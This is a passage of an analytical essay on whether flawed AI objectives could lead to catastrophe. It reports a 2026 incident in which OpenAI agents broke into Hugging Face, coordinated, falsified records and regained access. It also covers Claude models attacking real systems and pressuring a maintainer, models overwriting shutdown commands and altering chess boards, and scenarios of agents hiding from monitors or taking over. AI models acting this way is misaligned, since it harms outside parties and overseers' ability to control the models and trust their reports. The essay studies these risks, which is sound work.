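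OpenAI found that agents increasingly probed beyond the limits of their tasks during a training run that contributed to the main model. It says only that this may have contributed to the attack. That caution is reasonable, since increased probing in training doesn't prove that the reward caused the July attack. The agents had also learned in training to share information without permission, probably because OpenAI rewarded them for working together on other tasks.

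Impossible tasks made matters worse because the agents had no good way to stop. Zhong and colleagues had already found that letting OpenAI's models hand an impossible task to a person removed most of their cheating. OpenAI is now expanding training that rewards models for reporting a broken task or stopping safely. This is a sensible fix, but it depends on graders that can distinguish impossible tasks from feasible tasks that the model abandons.

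### Paperclips, a takeover or a botched test

Scott Alexander argued in *The Hugging Face Incident*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that the attack was a small-scale version of the paperclip story. He thought training models to complete long tasks had made the story relevant again, as AI 2027 had predicted, and that the agents had pursued success in ways their makers never intended.

Others, including the cybersecurity professor Oli Buckley, replied that the models hadn't "gone rogue", since they had no agenda of their own. Häggström quotes Buckley in *Going rogue* and answers that a paperclip maximiser has no agenda of its own either, only the goal people gave it. This is a good reply to anyone reassured by the absence of malice.

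The agents already had the right answer when they broke into a company to make it more certain that the answer would count. This also resembles the behaviour of Bostrom's machine, which keeps recounting its million paperclips.

But the comparison with the paperclip story has limits. Alexander first wrote that the AI was in some sense only doing what it was told, then corrected this in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, because the ExploitGym instructions called for the intended method. The agents' goal was also far more limited than making endless paperclips, and some of them refused to take part. The incident supports the part of the story in which a machine understands its makers and carries on regardless, but not the part in which its goal has no natural end.

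The same follow-up quotes Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, who warned that the attack might not show that alignment training fails, because he suspected that OpenAI had given some of the models none. OpenAI's redactions make it impossible to tell whether the research model had any. However, some of the agents that joined the attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on public release and had presumably been given its usual alignment training.

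Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, was more alarmed. She wrote that, compared with the cheating seen six months earlier, the incident felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover. The earlier cases had mostly involved single agents editing tests or finding answer files. In this incident, hundreds of agents worked together for days, passed projects on to successors and tried to falsify records.

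Cotra expects that within six months, agents will probably be able to run a hidden operation inside an AI company. In such an operation, they might weaken the systems meant to detect them and recruit newer models, while the company and then governments came to depend on the agents. On 19 July, according to OpenAI's technical report, agents running on a different research model found material that the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. This makes Cotra's scenario easier to imagine, because what one group of agents gained could outlast that group without anyone planning it.

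Still, "more than halfway" is an impression, since nobody knows how to measure the distance to a takeover. The remaining steps may also be of a different kind. An agent trying to pass a test has no obvious use for control of a company once the test is over, and Cotra acknowledges that these agents made little effort to hide from people. Her forecast depends on either agents with longer-lasting aims or a group of agents that keeps finding new reasons to hold on to what it has gained. The July attack makes the second more plausible but provides little evidence either way about the first.

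Sceptics saw a badly run test. In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, the law professor Kate Klonick (2026) argued that OpenAI had lowered its safeguards, failed to contain its models and then described its negligence as a sign of how powerful they were. She quoted the security expert Dan Guido, who called the incident "a containment failure with the safeties turned off". The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Did OpenAI’s New Model Go Rogue*, blamed OpenAI's "sloppiness" and pointed out that such systems are built to break into servers. In his view, a language model produced an odd plan and the software around it carried the plan out.

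Klonick and Newport were right about the negligence, and OpenAI's later admissions strengthened their case. But negligence explains only how the agents got out, not what they did next. Both wrote in July, before the detailed reports came out, and Newport's account of the agents' behaviour now looks weak. An odd plan might explain one agent, but it hardly explains the several hundred that recognised the attack as out of bounds and joined it anyway.

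Haldar, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, calls the attack a systems problem more than an alignment problem. That description may be more useful for preventing the next attack, since better isolation would work whatever the agents' objectives were. Klonick's proposals, which include independent audits and mandatory incident reporting, don't depend on the models' objectives either.

OpenAI has called the attack both an "outlier scenario" and a "warning shot", and the second description fits the evidence better. Its technical report, which uses the first, says the attack needed impossible tasks, great persistence and messages from other agents all at once. None of these conditions is rare. Faulty tasks are common in large test sets, companies train models to persist because customers want them to, and the agents rebuilt their message board within days of losing it.

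### The incidents at Anthropic and UK AISI

Anthropic had disclosed three similar incidents by the end of July, as Häggström noted, and later added a fourth. In each, a Claude model entered a real outside system during a cybersecurity test. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation, but a faulty set-up had given them access to the internet.

A false belief therefore explains much more here than it does at OpenAI, and it came from the people running the tests. If what they told the model had been true, attacking the target would have been harmless. Anthropic's own assessment found no attempt at concealment in the four cases, but it concluded that the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. The false belief may have started the attacks, but a more careful model would have checked whether the systems were real.

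The belief explains less in the UK AISI test, where Claude Mythos 5 sent malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. In UK AISI's replays, telling the model that its target was a real outsider did not make it attack less often. Reckless pursuit of the task is the better explanation. A flawed reward in training may have encouraged this, but nobody has traced the behaviour to a particular reward, whereas OpenAI partly did so for its own agents.

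The OpenAI agents knew that Hugging Face was real. They were wrong only about the scorer, and if someone had corrected them, they would probably have submitted the flags they had already worked out instead of attacking Hugging Face. OpenAI might then have taken the results as evidence of genuine skill.

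## Could a flawed objective lead to a catastrophe rather than a local failure?

After the July attack, Hugging Face still controlled its own servers and OpenAI could still switch off its agents, so people could repair the damage. A catastrophe requires harm that they can't repair. Such harm could occur if a system with a flawed objective gained enough power to stop anyone from correcting it. It could also occur if people handed so many decisions to many flawed systems that they couldn't regain control, even though no system had seized it.

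### Why would a machine seek power?

In 2008 Stephen Omohundro used microeconomics to address this question. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) summarises his argument that any efficient goal-directed system would try to make itself more efficient, protect its goal from changes, acquire resources and avoid shutdown, even if nobody programmed it to. Bostrom later gave a similar list, adding the pursuit of better technology.

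The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, quotes an example from Stuart Russell of how a flawed objective could lead to catastrophe. People ask a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Within weeks it has given every living person several kinds of tumour, because experimenting on everyone is the fastest way to find a cure. The system needs power over people only as a means to the cure, and is not hostile to them.

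Thorstad thinks that arguments of this kind run three claims together:

1. Power would help an agent achieve a wide range of goals.
2. A wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue power.
3. They would probably pursue so much of it that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control.

The first claim is hard to deny, but the argument for catastrophe depends on the third. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) similarly objects that these scenarios assume a machine with one overriding goal, whereas language models select from plausible replies partly at random and take the whole conversation into account.

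That objection to the paperclip maximiser is fair, but it is less reassuring about agents trained to finish long tasks. In July, hundreds of such agents put a test result ahead of a company's rights, even though they knew its computers were off limits. Having some idea of other people's rights was therefore not enough to restrain them.

### What Turner's theorem proves

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) used mathematics to study which actions are best under most reward functions, instead of asking what intelligent machines want. A reward function is a rule that assigns a reward to each situation.

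In a simplified version of their example, a robot in a corridor can switch itself off for good, go left into a room with one place to stay, or go right into a room with two. The doors lock behind it. Its objective is to maximise its average reward in the long run, so only where it ends up matters. Suppose the four possible endings are worth 1, 2, 3 and 4, in any of 24 possible orders.

| Choice | Possible endings | Orders in which it is the best choice |
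|---|---|---|
| Switch off | 1 | 6 |
| Go left | 1 | 6 |
| Go right | 2 | 12 |

The robot does best by avoiding shutdown in 18 of the 24 orders, even though nobody gave it a goal of surviving, because being off is only one of the four endings. For the original example, which has an extra spot in the left room, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) proves that avoiding shutdown is best for at least three-quarters of the ways of shuffling any set of rewards. It adds that in the video game Pac-Man, where staying alive leads to a vast number of situations, dying at once might be best for only one reward function in a million.

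The general proof works by swapping rewards. Suppose everything the robot could do after going left has a counterpart on the right. For every set of rewards that makes left the better choice, we can swap the rewards of the matching places to get a set that makes right better. Right is therefore the better choice at least as often as left, and if it also offers something extra, it is the better choice more often for at least some sets of rewards.

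Turner and colleagues define the power of a situation *s* as the average, over possible reward functions, of how well an agent could do from there:

Power(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of (*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*))

Here *V*\* is the best total reward the agent can achieve starting from *s*, and *R* is the reward for *s* itself, which it can no longer affect. Each reward counts γ times as much as the one a step earlier. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, being switched off has a power of 1/2. A room where the robot can stay in either of two places has a power of 2/3, the average value of the larger of two random numbers between 0 and 1. With *n* such places, power is *n*/(*n* + 1), so going from one place to nine raises it from 0.5 to 0.9, but going from a hundred to a million adds less than 0.01. On these assumptions, an agent has good reason to keep some options open but very little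 reason to take everything.

The robot's objective also has to give enough weight to later rewards. If it counted only the reward at the next step, the number of places beyond each door would make no difference.

The theorem covers agents that behave optimally in a world with a finite number of situations, all of which they can observe. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that most real tasks hide some information and that trained systems are rarely optimal, though they expect the main conclusions to generalise. The 2022 paper relaxes these conditions, and its result depends instead on whether changing an agent's target changes its choices. For example, suppose the robot picks at random among the endings worth at least 3. Averaged over the 24 orders, it still ends up off only a quarter of the time, so accepting a good-enough ending doesn't make it more likely to shut down.

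The extended result applies to some agents trained by reinforcement learning, under further assumptions about how they learn. But according to a footnote in a later version of the original paper, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *Turner et al. formal results*, the paper assumes that a reward function describes what the trained agent wants, which is roughly true of a chess program rewarded for winning but untrue in other cases. Turner's essay on reward explains why the assumption can fail. The theorem therefore doesn't cover today's language models unless we also assume that they choose actions to achieve goals of the right kind, which is the point in dispute.

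### Does the count tell us what a machine will do?

Even for the agents it covers, the theorem is far from showing that they would take over. Turner and colleagues conjecture that patient, optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense, but say they don't yet formally understand when this would happen. Thorstad adds that "power" in the theorem means only the ability to achieve one's goals, which even an agent devoted to saving the whales would want.

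His cleverest objection is a thought experiment called Dreamland, which replaces the off switch in the corridor with a sealed dormitory containing nine places, where the robot can only count sheep. There are now twelve possible endings, and in 75 per cent of the ways to rank them by reward, the top one is in the dormitory. By the same reasoning that made the robot avoid shutdown, it should now shut itself in the dormitory.

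If that conclusion is right, engineers have an easy way to make AI safe. If it's wrong, presumably because a sensible agent would see nine ways of counting sheep as much the same as being off, then the number of endings is a poor guide to what the agent will do, since it depends on how finely the theorist divides them. I don't expect anybody to build the dormitory, so the second case is the one that matters, and it weakens the theorem considerably.

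Thorstad also objects to treating every order of rewards as equally likely. For example, he would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her, and that isn't just luck. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of things he could do to her doesn't make him more likely to harm her. Turner and colleagues partly anticipated this objection. They noted that AI designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but that it may still be hard to find one that gives no incentive for harmful power-seeking.

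To show that training produces better values than chance, Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would give everybody tumours if its sole aim were to cure cancer quickly. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is weak evidence of how a model would act, because Claude Mythos 5 also recognised attacks as harmful when asked and made them anyway. Thorstad argues more convincingly that no known case of a misspecified or misgeneralised goal comes close to the degree of error his third claim requires. A small error, such as valuing green tea slightly too much, would make a system misaligned but not dangerous.

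The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), found only limited support for the convergence thesis. Gallow used decision theory to work out how a rational agent with random desires would tend to act. It would favour choices that leave less to chance, preserve its present desires and give it more choices later. As *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out, self-preservation is not on this list, and Gallow would give no better than even odds that the agent's choices promote its own survival. Preserving options also needn't mean disempowering people. In Thorstad's summary of Gallow's argument, disempowering people might reduce the agent's options by leaving it fewer others to interact with. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* goes further, arguing that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

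Different assumptions about shutdown help explain the disagreement about survival. In Turner's corridor, nothing more happens once the robot is off. In reality the world carries on, and an agent with random desires might well prefer what happens without it. But companies give their agents tasks rather than random desires, and an agent usually can't deliver coffee or finish a program once someone has switched it off. Designers' choices therefore make survival more useful to an AI than Gallow's random agent suggests, though they also make its goals less dangerous.

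### Tests on language models

Experiments have found something like this on a small scale. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critical review of research on AI scheming, describes a test in which models were asked to shut down partway through a series of maths problems. Sometimes they overwrote the shutdown command, even when explicitly told not to. In another test, agents playing chess against a powerful program occasionally altered the board in their favour, especially when told they could not win by normal play.

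Both results fit Russell's coffee robot, which disables its off switch to finish an errand. They don't show that a model would try to preserve itself after the errand, or that it would act against anything beyond the immediate obstacle. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tries to separate self-preservation from other explanations by checking whether a model is logically inconsistent, recommending that an outdated system be replaced with a better one but objecting when it is itself the outdated system. The bias shrinks as the replacement's advantage grows, which suggests a preference that other considerations can outweigh.

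*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) concludes that the philosophical criticisms don't remove the safety concern but do change what its defenders have to demonstrate. That seems right. They now have to show that a particular way of training makes systems pursue power beyond the needs of the task, not just that power is useful. METR's investigators knew of no such case outside artificial scenarios.

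*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* warns that people might also deliberately give a machine a drive to survive, even if it would not derive one from another goal. They might do this because they would be happy for AI to replace humanity or because they want a more human-like companion.

An AI that seeks power may still fail to get it. Swoboda and colleagues describe the usual argument, in which the AI gains power through an intelligence explosion, an idea the mathematician I. J. Good proposed in 1965. In this argument, an AI that can improve itself gets better at doing so, and may soon be so far ahead that nobody can anticipate or stop it. If progress were more gradual, people and other AI systems would have longer to react, and a power-seeking system would be more likely to fail visibly before it succeeded.

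### Losing the ability to steer

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano describes a gradual disaster in which machine learning makes people much better at achieving goals they can measure, but no better at achieving other goals. He thinks failure will probably not look like the familiar picture of a malicious AI that takes its creators by surprise.

Suppose a city uses AI systems to run its police, schools and hospitals, and rewards them for lower recorded crime, better exam results and shorter waiting times. At first, all three services really improve. Then the police system learns that people report fewer crimes when the form is longer, and lengthens it. Officials notice, shorten the form and add a survey of residents. LeCun expects this sort of repair, and it works for a while.

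As the systems multiply, however, faults appear faster than people can repair them. Suppose officials can fix 1,000 faults a year, and the systems produce 500 in the first year and double that number each year. Officials keep up for two years. By the end of the third they have a backlog of 1,000, and by the end of the fourth it is 4,000, even though no individual system has become worse.

The officials could use AI to find and fix the faults, but they would also have to reward that AI for something measurable, such as a fall in complaints. In Christiano's account, even the process of correcting objectives comes to optimise for easily measured goals. Eventually millions of systems, each optimising something simple, together work against large attempts at reform.

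In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano explained why people couldn't then just go back. He imagined that they had delegated all their work to 100 billion AI "employees". They would have no other way of getting the work done, and the system as a whole would be powerful enough to stop them from going back. Almost everyone doing anything in the world, counting the AIs, would oppose the change.

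Pinker's charge of stupidity doesn't apply to this scenario. The police system may understand what crime is, and it does what its makers rewarded. People adopt each system after it has done well in trials, rather than giving an untested machine control of the world, and their decision may be right given what they know. The harm comes from what all the systems leave out, and from measured results that keep improving while the harm builds up.

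It also avoids a weakness in the proxy theorems, which assume an optimiser that can take resources from everything its objective ignores. That assumption fits a society that runs most of its institutions this way much better than it fits a single robot, because the systems would be able to reach almost everything.

The early steps have good support. OpenAI's users gave flattering responses higher ratings, and models trained on people's feedback became more persuasive without being right more often. Russell's example of fossil fuel companies suggests that, even without AI, an organisation with a flawed objective can delay its own correction for decades after people have understood the flaw.

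The same cases leave much of the argument for catastrophe unsupported. GPT-4o's flattery lasted only days because users complained and OpenAI could restore the old model. Societies have long lived with bad measures, such as exam results and quarterly profits, and sometimes replace them. Christiano's scenario requires the damage to become permanent, but nobody has measured how close any institution is to that point. The prediction of a slow decline is also hard to test, because it is consistent with people still being in control in any given year.

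In *AI as Normal Technology*, the sceptics Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI to bring large, systemic harms, including greater inequality, less trust and weaker democracy. They cite the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's distinction between "decisive" risks, such as an open takeover, and "accumulative" risks, which build up gradually. But they blame people and companies who use AI for their own ends, and they think the result is unlikely to be existential. For years, the outcome they describe would look very similar to the one Christiano describes. The eventual difference would be whether people could still correct the problem through elections, legislation or lawsuits.

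The second half of Christiano's essay returns to power-seeking. Training, like a competitive economy, can favour patterns of behaviour that expand their own influence, and these might come to dominate a system and cause a sudden breakdown. A gradual loss of oversight would make such a breakdown more dangerous, because fewer people could foresee it.

### Multiplying Carlsmith's premises

Carlsmith assigned probabilities to the six premises of the power-seeking argument in 2021. All six concern what will happen by 2070, and each probability is conditional on the earlier premises being true.

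| Premise | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI that is highly capable, makes plans and understands what power would allow it to do | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build and use it | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build such systems so that they never seek unintended power than to build ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
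| Some of these systems do seek power, causing damage of more than about $1 trillion | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to about 5 per cent and called it highly unstable. In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10 per cent. It is easy to see how the total could double:

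| Change to the original figures | New total |
|---|---|
| The first two premises become certain | 9.9% |
| The third rises from 40% to 80% | 10.3% |
| The fourth falls from 65% to 10% | 0.8% |
| Every premise rises by 10 points, with the last capped at 100% | 12.7% |
| Every premise falls by 10 points | 1.6% |

The last two rows differ by a factor of about eight, yet few people could say with confidence whether a premise like these deserves 40 per cent or 50. The total is more useful for locating a disagreement than as a forecast. Thorstad's objections, for instance, apply to the third and fourth premises. Someone who accepted those objections and gave each of the two premises 10 per cent would get a total of about 0.2 per cent.

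The first two premises look much more likely to be true now than they did in 2021. Claude has since helped a mathematician prove the Riemann hypothesis, OpenAI's agents have carried out a break-in that lasted several days, and companies clearly want to build more capable agents. If we treat both premises as certain, the total probability rises to almost 10 per cent, even without new evidence about whether such systems would seek power. The July attack is some evidence for the fourth premise, though it caused far less than a trillion dollars of damage. Cotra's forecast of hidden operations inside AI companies would be much stronger evidence if it came true.

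In 2023, Belrose and Pope put the chance of a catastrophic takeover at roughly 1 per cent, about a tenth of Carlsmith's revised estimate. They disagree with him mainly about how hard it is to control what an AI wants, so more precise calculations wouldn't settle the matter.

Carlsmith's total also isn't an upper limit on the danger from flawed objectives, because it covers only catastrophes in which AIs seek power. These don't require a sudden leap in capability or a single dominant system, since the damage in his fourth and fifth premises can come from many AIs together. But his calculation leaves out the disaster of a society losing the ability to steer in the way Christiano's city might.

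### Is the risk "speculative"?

Narayanan and Kapoor would rather not use such numbers. They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that we don't know whether the true risk is zero but could find out through further research. They compare it to the risk from the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Whether it would hit was already determined, and more measurements resolved the question. They contrast this with a 10 per cent chance of nuclear war in the next decade, which they say mostly reflects how unpredictable the future is.

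*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that nobody has a sound basis for calculating the probability of an AI catastrophe. Insurers can calculate risk from past car accidents, and poker players can calculate odds from the composition of the deck. For AI, people have tried substitutes such as the extinction of animal species and the industrial revolution, but the paper finds that none of these is evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

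The AI Futures Project replies that the category is incoherent, because forecasts of nuclear war are not much better founded. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16 to 40 per cent, and two groups of skilled forecasters gave estimates of the yearly risk of dying in a nuclear war that differed by a factor of ten. A being with complete foreknowledge would give nuclear war and AI catastrophe each a probability of either 0 or 100 per cent. The AI Futures Project accepts that AI catastrophe is harder to forecast, but considers this a difference of degree.

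The AI Futures Project also thinks the category is a poor guide to action, and uses COVID-19 as an example. On 3 March 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen described two camps. One extrapolated from the growth in cases, while the other thought the very bad scenarios unlikely, even if its members couldn't say exactly why. Waiting for proof of the assumptions behind the growth curve would have meant acting too late. The example is a little convenient because the alarm proved justified, and the AI Futures Project partly acknowledges this by mentioning the 1910 scare over Halley's Comet, which proved unfounded. But its argument doesn't depend on the example, because being very uncertain about a danger is no reason to act as if we were certain of safety.

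For example, if there is a 90 per cent chance that the true risk is zero and a 10 per cent chance that it is 20 per cent, the overall risk is 2 per cent, the same as the asteroid's. I made up these figures, and Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly object to that. But the asteroid was also a speculative risk by their definition, and astronomers responded by measuring it more carefully rather than lowering its priority.

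The comparison with an asteroid also fails in a way that matters for policy. YR4's path didn't depend on what anyone thought about it. Whether a flawed objective leads to catastrophe depends partly on facts that research could uncover, such as what a given kind of training does to a model's goals. It also depends partly on what companies and governments decide to do, which makes it much more like nuclear war.

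People may even worry too much about a risk because it is hard to analyse. *We should expect to worry more about speculative risks* suggests that the people who study existential risks may be particularly worried about misaligned AI largely because the danger is so hard to analyse, which makes even a very small risk hard to rule out. It adds that this worry can still be rational. *X-Risk Agnosticism* has a similar starting point and reaches the moderate conclusion that someone who doubts a catastrophe will happen, but is unsure, should still want society to spend a non-trivial amount on investigating and possibly reducing the risk.

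The two sides agree on more in practice than their language suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor want more research on AI's risks, compulsory reporting of serious incidents, protection for whistleblowers and early warning systems, all of which would help against both power-seeking AI and ordinary misuse. They disagree with the AI Futures Project about measures that would reduce one risk but increase the other. Restricting powerful AI to a few companies might make a superintelligence easier to contain, but it would also concentrate power and leave everybody relying on the same few defences. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, though their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute acknowledges that governments have so far been reluctant to pay for it.
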